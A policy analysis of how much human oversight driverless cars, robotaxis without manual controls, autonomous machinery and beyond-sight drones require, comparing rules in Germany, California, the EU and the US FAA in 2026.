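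Some of that evidence has become harder for outsiders to see. California used to make companies report how often their test drivers took over, though the counts were difficult to compare because drivers at different companies took over for different reasons. The new rules instead require reports of hard braking, stalled cars and system failures, including each time a system failure makes a test driver take over. But companies may not have to report a takeover as a system failure if the software was working and made a bad decision, and those takeovers matter most when deciding whether the car still needs its driver.

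Removing the operator in stages works only if a company can go back a stage. Waymo went back in November, when it stopped driverless freeway rides but kept testing on freeways with people at the wheel. Tesla would find this much harder with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026. The same day, the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 cars (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). US manufacturers certify their own cars, and Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all the federal standards that apply to it. NHTSA will examine how far that certification relied on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply. Tesla considers the car exempt from the rules on manual controls, according to DaSilva's *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab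 And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (2026).

Zoox requested and, on July 30, received federal approval to charge for rides in its own car, which has no steering wheel, subject to state and local approval. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained that Zoox hadn't provided detailed evidence that the car was safe, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). NHTSA has also proposed letting robotaxis operate without brake pedals, but that rule was still pending as of July.

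Removing the steering wheel from a driverless car need not make it crash more often, because nobody is in the driver's seat to use it. Removal also prevents a frightened passenger from grabbing the wheel. The drawback is that people can do less after something has gone wrong. A firefighter can't get in and drive the car away from a hydrant. California's DMV can order a company to put a test driver back in its cars, but a test driver in a Cybercab could do little more than watch unless Tesla attached temporary controls.

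### What the law requires of people

Germany, California, the European Union and the US aviation regulator have each had to decide what a person must still do.

| Rules | Required person | Must they watch continuously? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless road vehicles | A technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres | No | In force since 2021 |
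| California, driverless cars and trucks | Remote staff who can immobilise the vehicle | No, after the safety-driver phase | Adopted in April 2026 and phased in since |
| EU, autonomous mobile machinery | A supervisor who can stop it, restart it or move it to safety | No | Due to apply from January 20, 2027 |
| US, drones beyond the operator's sight | Currently a certified pilot for each drone, under a waiver or special approval; the proposal allows staff to oversee several | The pilot oversees each flight | Final version of the new rule due on December 7 |

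Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a technical supervisor for each driverless vehicle, but the supervisor doesn't have to watch it. The vehicle must detect its own limits, signal for help when needed, and reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people. It may run only in areas that the authorities have approved. These rules fit the evidence well because they don't rely on a person noticing a rare failure within seconds to keep people safe.

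The weak point is the requirement that a vehicle also go to a minimal risk condition if it loses its link to the supervisor. This is sensible for one vehicle, but a mobile network failure across a city could stop every driverless vehicle there within minutes, even those that could have finished their trips safely.

California requires a safety driver at first and later lets the company remove the driver. This order is reasonable because an operator is most useful while the robot still fails often. In the driverless phase, remote assistants must be trained, hold a driving licence and be able to immobilise the car. The California State Assembly confirmed with the DMV that a foreign licence meets the licence requirement. A licence shows that someone knows how to drive, but there is little evidence that it would prevent errors like the one the remote agent made in Austin.

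The state also requires companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Remote staff are well suited to handling these calls because a firefighter has already noticed the problem and can explain it. The rule would have helped during the blackout if companies had employed enough people to meet it. Since October, California has also been able to fine a company whose car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

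The rules on working hours have less support. A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for up to 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, and remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. The truck limit, like Uber's limits on its safety drivers' shifts, helps with tiredness but not with fading attention. There is also no common limit on transmission delay. Companies decide for themselves how much delay is dangerous, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The evidence supports setting a delay limit for people who steer vehicles remotely.

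California's decision to allow driverless heavy trucks is still in dispute. The Teamsters union sued the DMV over it in August, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. The state requires 500,000 test miles for trucks, ten times as many as for cars. The higher requirement is sensible because a truck can do more damage, but 500,000 miles is still far too few to measure a death rate.

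The EU's machinery regulation covers robots such as driverless forklifts and farm vehicles, but not robot vacuum cleaners, which come under the rules for household appliances. An autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisory function, which lets a person remotely receive information and give a few simple orders. The machine must not run unless this function is active. Depending on the risk, it also needs a fenced area or sensors that detect people and animals.

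Limiting the supervisor to simple orders is well supported, given what happened when Tesla's remote staff tried to steer around obstacles. But under the regulation, the machine is also supposed to alert the supervisor to unforeseen dangers, including imminent ones. The machine can't send an alert about a failure it doesn't detect, and when it does detect a danger, it should usually stop before anyone reads the alert, so the fence and the sensors will probably prevent more injuries than the supervisor.

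US rules require a drone's pilot to keep it in sight and to fly only one at a time, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes an exception. In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The drones would largely fly themselves, and the people overseeing them would give simple commands instead of steering. The final version was still under government review as of December 3, 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

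Removing manual control makes sense because it prevents the kind of landing errors that damaged so many Army Hunters. Avoiding other aircraft is harder. Drones would have to avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. In some areas, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones, but Ryan notes exceptions around airports, in busy airspace and over the most crowded places.

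This leaves the pilot of the other aircraft to watch for a rare event. A pilot who is flying at 100 knots and first sees the drone 300 metres ahead has about six seconds to avoid it, even if the drone is hovering. FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. In January the agency reopened this part of the proposal for public comment. The evidence on human attention favours requiring every aircraft in the area to broadcast its position, so that the drone, rather than the pilot, can avoid a collision.
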